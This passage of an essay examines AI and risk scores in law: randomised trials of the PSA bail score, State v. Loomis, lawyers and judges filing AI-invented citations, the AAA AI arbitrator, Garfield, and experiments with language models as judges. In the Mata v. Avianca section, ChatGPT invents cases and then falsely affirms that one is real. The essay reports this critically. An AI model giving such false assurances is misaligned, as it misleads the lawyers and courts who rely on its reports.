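In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the first randomised trial of such a score. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge (officially a court commissioner) received the PSA in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, including those from a two-year follow-up.

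The score shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for a new arrest, like the imaginary shoplifter, 45% avoided cash bail when the judge had the score, compared with 58% when she did not. But new criminal activity did not differ significantly, occurring in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly either.

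Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may be poor at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have little effect on what defendants do, which would limit the benefit of better predictions. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay it. Before these results were available, a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county's judges would receive the PSA in all eligible cases from January 2020.

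#### Whether the score improved the judge's decisions

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied accuracy using interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
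| Released, PSA recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Set bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Set bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The score therefore had more effect on who had to pay bail than on how many people did.

A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime (a failed release) or by imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it (needless bail). Researchers can count failed releases but not needless bail, because they never see how defendants given bail would have behaved if released without it.

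Random assignment solves this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom *N* would not offend if released. Nobody knows *N*, but it should be about the same in both groups because defendants are assigned at random. The judge releases 750 people in each group. Without the score, 560 of them behave and 190 offend. With it, 580 behave and 170 offend. She has therefore imposed needless bail on *N* − 560 people in the first group and *N* − 580 in the second. Whatever *N* is, the score has prevented 20 cases of needless bail and 20 failed releases. The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so they must not know whether she saw it.

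In the actual trial, the judge moved towards the PSA's recommendations, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error.

#### Whether the score alone would have done better

The PSA never set bail by itself, but the trial data give a range for how well it could have done. The researchers know what happened when the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail. They lack the outcome only when the judge set bail and the PSA recommended release, so they can calculate the PSA's performance under the most and least favourable assumptions about those cases.

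A rough calculation from the 943 cases that the judge decided without the score illustrates this. She released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail. The overall rate of new crime was 25%, so suppose that it was 30% among these higher-risk people. The PSA would then have stopped 58 failed releases but imposed needless bail on 137 people. In another 89 cases, it would have released someone on whom she set bail. Even if all 89 would have committed no new crime, the PSA would still have imposed needless bail 48 more times than the judge. Its total number of errors could be anywhere from 10 fewer than hers to 168 more, depending on how many of those 89 people would have committed a new crime.

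The published estimates, which use more information about each case, show a similar pattern. Using the PSA alone would have led to significantly more needless bail than the judge's decisions did, with no significant difference in failed releases. Its total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white defendants. The judge was clearly preferable if needless bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a failed release. Below that ratio, neither was clearly preferable.

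This result differs from most of the diagnostic trials, where the AI alone did best. It also seems to conflict with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm. The two studies used different tools, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the "same human judge" deciding with and without the score. If that judge resembled the best 10% of judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, both results could be right.

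#### A test with a language model

The same method can evaluate any algorithm on past cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024, preprint) gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and bail. It chose bail more often than the judge did, chose it needlessly much more often, and made more errors overall.

Llama 3 is several generations old, so the result does not show how a current model would perform. But even a much better model could learn little from the same short list of facts. A more useful test would also give the model what the judge reads, such as the police account of the arrest.

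### Harsher judges in Utah

A second trial shows how much the result depends on the court. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision from written files without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. In 53% of all cases decided without the score, and 46% of those decided with it, they demanded cash bail although the PSA favoured release. The share of defendants who avoided cash bail rose from about 18% without the score to 24% with it.

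Whether that was an improvement depends on how much harm one attributes to bail. The greater the harm, the wider the range of assumptions under which the data support giving judges the score. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient in Utah, so a county cannot safely rely on another county's trial of the score.

### What an accurate decision means

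A judge with a perfectly calibrated risk score must still decide how much risk justifies detention. Suppose that detention always prevents an offence, and that jailing someone who would not offend is *k* times as bad as releasing someone who does. If *p* is the chance that the defendant will offend if released, the judge should detain him only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% if she considers the two errors equally bad, and 75% if she considers needless jail three times as bad. Two judges who agree about a defendant's risk can therefore disagree about whether to detain him without either having made a mistake.

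Detention does not always prevent an offence, however. Imai and colleagues point out that a conventional score predicts what will happen if the judge releases the defendant, but not whether bail would change it. Some people will offend, or stay out of trouble, whatever the judge decides. Bail stops others from offending, and it may lead a few to offend who otherwise would not, for instance because they lost a job while in jail. APPR's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices* describes a study in which unnecessary detention raised the odds of a later arrest. Two defendants with the same score may therefore need opposite decisions. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would account for what happens under each decision, but have not built one.

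#### Fairness between groups

A risk score can be equally accurate for two groups by one measure but not by another. In this invented example, the tool flags 60% of the people in each group who will be arrested again, and 60% of the people it flags are arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later arrested | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged as high risk | 400 | 200 |
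| Flagged and later arrested | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged but not arrested | 160 | 80 |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 27% | 10% |

Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to be arrested, but a harmless person in group A is far more likely to be flagged. No adjustment can make all of these measures equal unless the groups have the same arrest rate or the tool predicts perfectly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most validation studies check only how often people with a given score are arrested in each group, and that few compare the shares of harmless people flagged.

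The arrest rates may be misleading, because they depend on where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. The Government Performance Lab's *Advancing Pretrial Justice* reports that black residents of Dane County made up 5% of the population but 44% of referrals to pretrial services between 2018 and 2020. A tool that leaves out race still uses records shaped by these differences.

Racial disparities can remain when judges make the decision. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, cites research showing that New York City's judges neither follow the recommendations nor treat racial groups consistently. Anwar and colleagues found smaller disparities among judges who followed a tool more often, but in Dane County, following the PSA alone would have led to more needless bail for non-white defendants than the judge's decisions did. A court has to compare the disparities produced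 by using the score with those of its own judges.

#### Facts outside the score

The best reason for allowing overrides is that a judge may know something the risk score leaves out, such as why a defendant missed a court date. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that a few judges use such facts well and most do not. A court could ask judges to record their reason for each override and later check which reasons predicted defendants' behavior. If an address in another state turned out to be irrelevant, for example, the court could tell its judges to stop counting it against defendants.

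### The limits set in *State v. Loomis*

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how far a judge may rely on a score when sentencing. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

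Loomis argued that using the scores to sentence him violated his right to due process. The company kept its formula secret, so he could not challenge it. The scores also described groups of similar offenders rather than him individually, and they considered his gender. The court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* but limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also warn judges about the secret formula, the reliance on group data and the concern that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

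The ruling thus requires semi-automation in sentencing. The objection about secrecy would not apply to the PSA, whose formula is public. The other two limits are hard to enforce, because a judge can nearly always find other reasons for a sentence, such as the seriousness of the offence, even if the score was decisive. Loomis's judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and no appeal court can test such a statement. The same difficulty arises when a judge signs a ruling that an AI has drafted. A randomised trial can detect a score's influence over many cases, as one did in Dane County, but it cannot identify the individual defendants whose bail would have been different without the score.

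## Lawyers who filed invented citations

When a lawyer asks an AI for case law and files what it gives her, the work is semi-automated, because she signs the document and is responsible for it. Since 2023, hundreds of lawyers have signed filings without opening the cases they cited, some of which did not exist. A quick database search can expose an invented case, but someone has to read a real one to find out whether it supports the argument.

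### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what happened next.

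Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, which it did without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. None of the prompts that Castel quotes asked whether the argument was right.

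Schwartz had only excerpts of these decisions. He could not find the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, but assumed that it was unpublished or hard to get. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him, so he checked only the style and grammar and did not look up any of the cases or ask how Schwartz had found them.

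Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. The court also searched for the cases, then ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and in April he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The text of *Varghese* starts with a claim over one man's death, then switches to another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. A second invented decision cites itself as a precedent. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was.

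He admitted the truth in late May. In June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith by standing by the cases and misleading the court. LoDuca, for example, had obtained more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had told the truth when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases.

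### A firm with a policy and training

Schwartz did not know that ChatGPT could invent a case. Richard Rollo, who signed a brief with similar errors in January 2026, chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware law firm. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and that more than 200 employees had completed its training. Rollo was leading a test of an AI search tool and used it to draft and shorten arguments in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without checking them.

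The lawyer's opponents told the court that his brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. He filed a corrected version the next day. The judge then ordered him to explain, noting that he had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*). The corrected brief still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the idea that people who run an organisation nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. That idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about spending company money for personal benefit.

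Something similar happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, in April 2026. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports the firm's admission that its lawyers had not followed its AI policies when they prepared a bankruptcy motion. According to PYMNTS, a second internal review also missed the errors, and opposing lawyers found them. Opponents gain from finding a mistake, so they may search harder than a colleague who expects the work to be sound.

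### Judges who withdrew their orders

Courts have made the same mistake. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* describes how two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors. The errors included misquoted state law, invented quotations from defendants and references to people who had no part in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

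Wingate's law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Neals wrote to the committee's chairman that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research despite a chambers ban, which Neals had communicated only verbally. TribLive reports that neither ruling went through the chambers' usual review and that Neals has since put his policy in writing.

An error in a ruling is more dangerous than one in a brief. The other side can answer a brief before the judge decides, but a ruling takes effect before the parties can try to get it undone.

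### The count of known cases

The main record of these cases is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026 and 2,334 by late November. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

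Most of the filers are not lawyers. Vaquill, a legal data company, found 1,492 American cases in the October version, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The total may now be growing more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. These add up to 1,390, but the database grew by 1,644 between mid-December and late November. So Charlotin has probably added about 250 older decisions as he found them, and the counts for recent quarters will rise in the same way. Courts can also take months to rule. Rollo filed his brief in January, and the court did not punish him until November.

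The database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Suppose courts catch 500 lawyers in a year. That would be one for every 200 AI-assisted briefs if lawyers filed 100,000, and one for every 4,000 if they filed two million. The database also omits errors that nobody noticed, and bad research behind a contract or a letter of advice, which no judge or opponent reads. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

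### Real cases that do not support the argument

An invented citation is the easiest of an AI's legal errors to catch, since anyone can look it up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake with what would reveal it:

| Mistake | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A search in a free database |
| The case exists but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
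| A later court overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

Each step down the table takes more time or knowledge. If a brief cites 30 cases and each search takes a minute, a lawyer can confirm in half an hour that they all exist. Confirming that they support her argument takes seven and a half hours if she spends 15 minutes reading the relevant part of each. A lawyer in a hurry may do only the first check and think she has done both.

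ChatGPT also made the subtler kind of error in *Mata*. The invented *Varghese* opinion cites some real decisions for points about bankruptcy that they do not contain. One of them is about punishing lawyers for misconduct. These errors did little extra harm because the opinion was so obviously false, but they would be hard to spot in an otherwise competent brief.

### Error rates in legal research tools

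Companies that sell legal research tools have tried to prevent invented citations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of real documents and writes its answer from what it finds. Some vendors advertised the results as free of hallucinations, meaning statements the AI made up. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest providers, and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without such a search. Still, if a lawyer bases a brief on five answers and each has a 17% chance of being wrong, there is a 61% chance that at least one is.

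Those tools are now more than two years old, and current ones are probably better, but they have not eliminated the problem. In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. Vaquill found 30 to 40 American cases that name a tool sold to lawyers and about 57 that name ChatGPT or another GPT model, but most cases do not identify the tool. Without knowing how many lawyers use each product, nobody can tell from these numbers which is safer.

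Newer tests cover whole briefs. Harvey, which makes AI for law firms, had AI models write briefs in real cases. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. These mistakes are in the lower half of the table, and looking up the citations would not reveal them.

### What AI adds to legal work

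Lawyers accept these risks because AI saves them a lot of time. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomised trial, in which law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and unevenly. Where it improved, the weakest students gained most.

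Schwarcz and other colleagues then tested two newer systems in *AI-Powered Lawyering*: Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves real sources, and o1-preview, the OpenAI model that did well on emergency cases in Boston. Each student completed six tasks, two with each system and two without AI, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). Students did better work with AI in four of the six tasks. Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* reports productivity gains of 34% to 140%. The first release covered 127 students, and Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the published version.

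According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. The o1-preview model produced the best analysis, with greater depth, but it also introduced new hallucinations, so its output needed more checking.

If productivity means work done per hour, a four-hour memo would take about three hours at the lower end of the range and one hour and 40 minutes at the upper end. At 15 minutes a case, the time saved would be enough to read four to nine cases. A lawyer can therefore check every case in a memo that relies on only a few and still finish early, but properly checking a brief with 30 could take all the time saved. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it does not show whether the students improved on the AI's work or made it worse.

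AI may not damage lawyers' skills if they use it at the right point in a task. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz discusses a later trial in which students who used AI early in a task did better afterwards, even without it. This result is more encouraging than those of the experiments with programmers, though the trial covered a single exercise, not years of practice.

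### The duty to check and who pays

In American federal courts, the lawyer's duty comes from Rule 11. Anyone who signs or files a document, or later defends it, certifies that, as far as she knows after a reasonable inquiry, the law supports her arguments. Delaware's Court of Chancery, where Rollo filed his brief, has almost the same rule. Will held that a lawyer cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program. In England, the court in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* likewise held that a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research must check it, as she would a trainee's work.

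According to Vaquill, the American Bar Association says that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. But no judge is likely to consider it reasonable to cite a case without checking that it exists. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a recent rule in one American state that explicitly requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

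Several people usually handle a brief, and courts have divided the blame among them in different ways. In *Mata*, the drafter, the signer and the firm shared one fine. In *Leiske*, the signer had to pay $2,500 himself. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) confirms that the firm paid nothing. The rule makes a firm jointly responsible except in exceptional circumstances, and Brinsa reports that Will counted this firm's policy and training as exceptional.

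By contrast, an English judge blamed the law firm rather than the solicitor for two invented citations. Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases* reports that he called the error "in substance a failure of management" and made the firm pay the wasted costs. In another Delaware case, this one in federal court, a judge found three lawyers at fault but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

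Excusing the firm in *Leiske* gives other firms a good reason to write a policy and train their staff, but little reason to check whether anyone follows the policy. The English approach does, since a firm that will be held responsible for an unchecked brief has to make time for checking. Sparing the local lawyer is harder to defend, because a court that requires a local signature presumably wants someone to read the document, and a lawyer who receives it too late to read can refuse to sign.

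### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT* reports that Castel considered the publicity around *Mata* a reason not to impose a harsher penalty. The programmer Simon Willison also expected the story to make many lawyers more careful, an expectation he calls naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Known cases involving American lawyers multiplied in the following years, though lawyers also used AI far more, and there might have been even more cases without the sanctions.

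The usual penalty is small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, skipping the seven and a half hours of reading saves her $2,250. If one unchecked brief in 50 led to a $3,000 penalty, her average loss would be $60 per brief. A lawyer who thinks only about the typical fine therefore has little reason to read the cases, though embarrassment and lost clients may hurt her far more than the fine, and the largest sum in the database is over $110,000.

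Even a fine and public criticism do not always stop a lawyer from filing invented citations again. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a ruling against a lawyer named Rajan, whom the same court had already fined $2,500. Rajan asked the judge for whatever was reasonable "to stop me from this nonsense".

Courts also reduce penalties for lawyers who confess quickly. One federal judge in the District of Delaware imposed no sanction on a lawyer who disclosed his errors promptly and took full responsibility. In June 2026 another court suspended two lawyers for six months and said that they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI. This leniency encourages lawyers to correct the record, which protects the other side and the court, but it also lowers the penalty for failing to check citations in the first place.

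If the fall in cases during 2026 is real, sanctions may not be the main cause. Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI, though he has developed an automatic reference checker and may be inclined to see the problem as a technical one. Lawyers have not stopped using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More use and fewer known cases would be consistent with either better tools or more careful lawyers.

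### Automatic citation checking

Software is better suited than a lawyer to finding invented cases because it can look up every citation in every brief without lapses in attention. The Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, offers a service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. Courts could run this check whenever someone files a document. That would also help people without lawyers, who have the same duty under Rule 11 but often lack legal training and access to paid databases.

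A court should not automatically reject a brief because a citation is flagged, since no database is complete. If a database contained 98% of real cases, a brief with 30 genuine citations would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. The software could instead request a copy of the flagged decision from the filer. Langham (2026) describes a firm that adopted a similar rule after filing false quotations, and now requires a PDF of the opinion behind every quotation. The copy has to come from a court or a legal database, because the lawyers in *Mata* answered the order for copies with more text from ChatGPT.

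Software can also check whether quoted words appear in the cited opinion. That would have caught the invented quotations in Rollo's first brief but not the false descriptions in his second, because he had removed the quotation marks. An AI could compare each description with the case, but it might misread the case too, and a lawyer who saw no warning might not read the case herself.

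## The AI arbitrator and the AI law firm

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which two sides agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. Since 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs such cases, has offered an AI that drafts the award for a human arbitrator to revise and sign, which is semi-automation. Garfield, an English law firm built around an AI, pursues small debts. Its founder planned to move from checking every document to checking a sample, which would be full automation. In experiments, language models have applied the law more strictly than judges did. Courts have begun to ask whether a decision made by an AI is valid.

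### From the parties' papers to a signed award

The American Arbitration Association's AI tool handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents. A plasterer who says a builder still owes him $10,000, for example, would submit the contract, his invoices and their messages. Nobody testifies, so the AI doesn't have to judge whether a witness is lying. Both sides must opt in, and if either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the rest of the process.

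| What the AI produces | Who checks it | Do the parties see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources | The parties | Yes |
| A summary of the whole case, with the key issues and a timeline | The parties, then the arbitrator | Yes |
| An analysis of each key issue | The arbitrator | No |
| A draft award that cites the record | The arbitrator | No |

The arbitrator can correct the analysis before the AI drafts the award, so she has more than one chance to catch a mistake. The parties' check is probably stronger, because each side knows the facts and has money at stake, but it covers only the summaries. If the AI misreads the payment clause in its analysis, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award binds both sides. Many California judges publish a tentative ruling so that lawyers can challenge it at the hearing. The AAA could show the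 parties its draft award for the same purpose, although this would take back some of the time saved.

The AAA trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). In Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), the lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler put the number of documents-only cases used at about 1,400, while Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* gives more than 1,500. A system trained on past awards learns what arbitrators tend to decide, including any mistakes they tend to make. It may also do badly on types of contract that were rare in those cases.

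### Time, cost and the missing revision rate

The AAA advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. Its article *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published three weeks before the launch, attributes nearly the same figures to "early testing", so they may not describe real cases. The time figure is also hard to reconcile with the AAA's claim, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), that the tool can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a saving of 40–50%.

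The AAA does not state on its page how many cases the system has handled. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who led the AAA until October 2026, said that a great many requests had come in. The law firm Quinn Emanuel was unsure whether the system would become widely used.

The page also omits how often arbitrators change the AI's draft. Without that rate, nobody outside the AAA can begin to tell careful review from nominal review. *The AI Arbitrator: A Worthwhile Experiment*, an opinion piece that the AAA published in May 2026, acknowledges the fear that arbitrators will rubber-stamp drafts, but its author prefers to believe that they will be "extra vigilant". The doctors in the planted-error experiments presumably meant to be vigilant too, and that didn't prevent mistakes.

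Even a published rate of changes to the AI's drafts would need to be compared with the AI's error rate. Suppose arbitrators change the result in two of every 100 drafts. If the AI got ten results wrong, they missed at least eight errors. If it got only one wrong, they made at least one correct result wrong. To estimate the AI's error rate, the AAA could give some case files to a second arbitrator who never sees the draft. Arbitrators often disagree with each other, so the AAA would also need to compare how often they do so with how often they disagree with the AI. It should count changes to the result or the amount separately from changes of wording, since an arbitrator who rewrites every paragraph may still have accepted the AI's conclusion without question.

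The Resolution Simulator, a related product that uses the same AI, gives one party a non-binding decision before it files a case. A party could rewrite its arguments until the Simulator's decision favoured it, and then propose the AI Arbitrator to the other side. The other side could do the same, but the human arbitrator would then be reviewing a draft written by the same AI that both parties had tuned their arguments to.

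### Garfield and small debts

Garfield handles an earlier stage of a dispute. The Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised it in 2025 as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. At launch it charged £2 for a polite reminder to the debtor and £50 to file a claim. The AI reads the invoice and contract, drafts the letters and the claim form, and prepares documents up to trial. It does not argue in court, and a judge decides any case that reaches a hearing.

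The regulator emphasised two safeguards. The system takes no step until the client approves it, and it does not suggest case law, which almost eliminates the risk of invented precedents. Named solicitors are responsible for what the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance like any other. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded Garfield, said that he would check every output at first and later check only a sample. The plan for prescriptions in Utah is similar. However, Doctronic needed an exemption from licensing law, while Garfield did not because solicitors run it and hold the licence.

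Once the solicitors check only a sample of the documents, the client is the only person who approves each one. In the terms used for the Utah prescriptions, the client is in the loop and the solicitors are on the loop. The client knows whether the customer paid, so she can catch factual mistakes that a solicitor would miss. She may not know whether the claim names the right company or asks for too much interest.

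An error in Garfield's claim form should do less harm than one in an AAA award because the debtor can answer the claim, but many debtors don't. In England, court staff can then enter a default judgment for a fixed sum without a judge considering whether the claim is right. If Garfield's solicitors didn't sample that claim, no professional will have examined it. A cheap service for creditors therefore needs to sample undefended claims especially well.

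### Language models as appeal judges

Neither system lets an AI decide a dispute alone, so evidence on how well it would do so comes from experiments. In one published by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in 2016, about 30 American federal judges each had 55 minutes to decide an invented appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether a fairly weak precedent supported the conviction and how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which had no legal relevance. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the more and less sympathetic defendants.

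Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave the same appeal to GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). Unlike the judges, but like the law students in the same experiment, the model followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. They tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a different experiment, in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

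GPT-4o is the better judge by one standard, though this doesn't make it nearly twice as good overall. If a defendant's likeability is legally irrelevant, two people who did the same thing should get the same result, and in the first experiment they were more likely to get it from GPT-4o. A judge who applies the rule as written also helps a business predict whether it will win before it sues.

But following precedent is only part of a judge's job. A precedent can be weak, as this one was, or its reasoning may not fit a case its author never imagined. Judges can distinguish it, and higher courts can overrule it, which is how much of the common law has developed. A judge who departs from a rule because it would produce an injustice may be doing her job well and still be scored as wrong. The experiments cannot separate her from a judge who skimmed the materials or liked the defendant. To separate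 them, researchers would need a mix of cases in which experienced lawyers agreed beforehand that the rule should not be followed and cases in which it should. A good judge would depart from the rule only in the first kind.

A score of 100% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each experiment uses variations of a single dispute. Running a model on that dispute many times shows that the model is consistent, not that it would be right about other disputes. Consistency also makes mistakes harder to notice. If one judge in ten misreads a new statute, the others will reach different results, and an appeal court will probably settle the matter. If a single model decides every case and misreads the statute, every litigant gets the same wrong answer, and there are no conflicting rulings to reveal the mistake.

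### The claim to a human decision

Some people would object to an AI judge even if it made no mistakes. They think a person who loses a case is owed a decision made by a human. Some arguments for this view are stronger than others, and some apply to courts but not to arbitration.

One argument concerns reasons. In a case about an arbitrator's use of AI, a Quebec court held that a decision is legitimate because of the reasoning of the person who made it, and that a justification supplied from outside cannot replace that reasoning. An AI could reach a result in one way and print an argument that had little to do with how it got there. But the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment did something similar. Their written reasons discussed policy and the precedent, though the precedent had no measurable effect on the outcome. The defendants' characteristics had a large effect, but the reasons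 did not mention them. Written reasons are still useful because they give the losing party something to check and appeal against. A reader can check an AI's reasons in the same way, so this argument supports a right to reasons more than a right to a human author.

A hearing matters more to many people. Somebody who has lost money or a job may want to tell her story to a person who could be moved by it. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than similar ones before a human judge. Giving the parties a hearing and reasons they could understand closed part of the gap. A documents-only arbitration has no hearing, so the plasterer and the builder give up little of the chance to be heard by a person when they choose the AI.

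The argument from authority is the strongest one for courts. A judge can take a person's house or liberty without consent because the public has given judges that power and can hold them to account for its use, and nobody has given that power to a software company. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so it is harder to object if two contractors knowingly agree that an AI should decide. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) quotes practitioners who call consent the "cornerstone" of the AAA's model.

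Consent means less when one side writes the contract. According to Bloomberg Government, the AAA expects the tool to expand eventually into consumer and employment disputes. Many employees accept an arbitration clause because they need the job, and they would have no more choice if the clause also specified an AI. The AAA could preserve real consent by asking both sides to agree to the AI again after a dispute arises.

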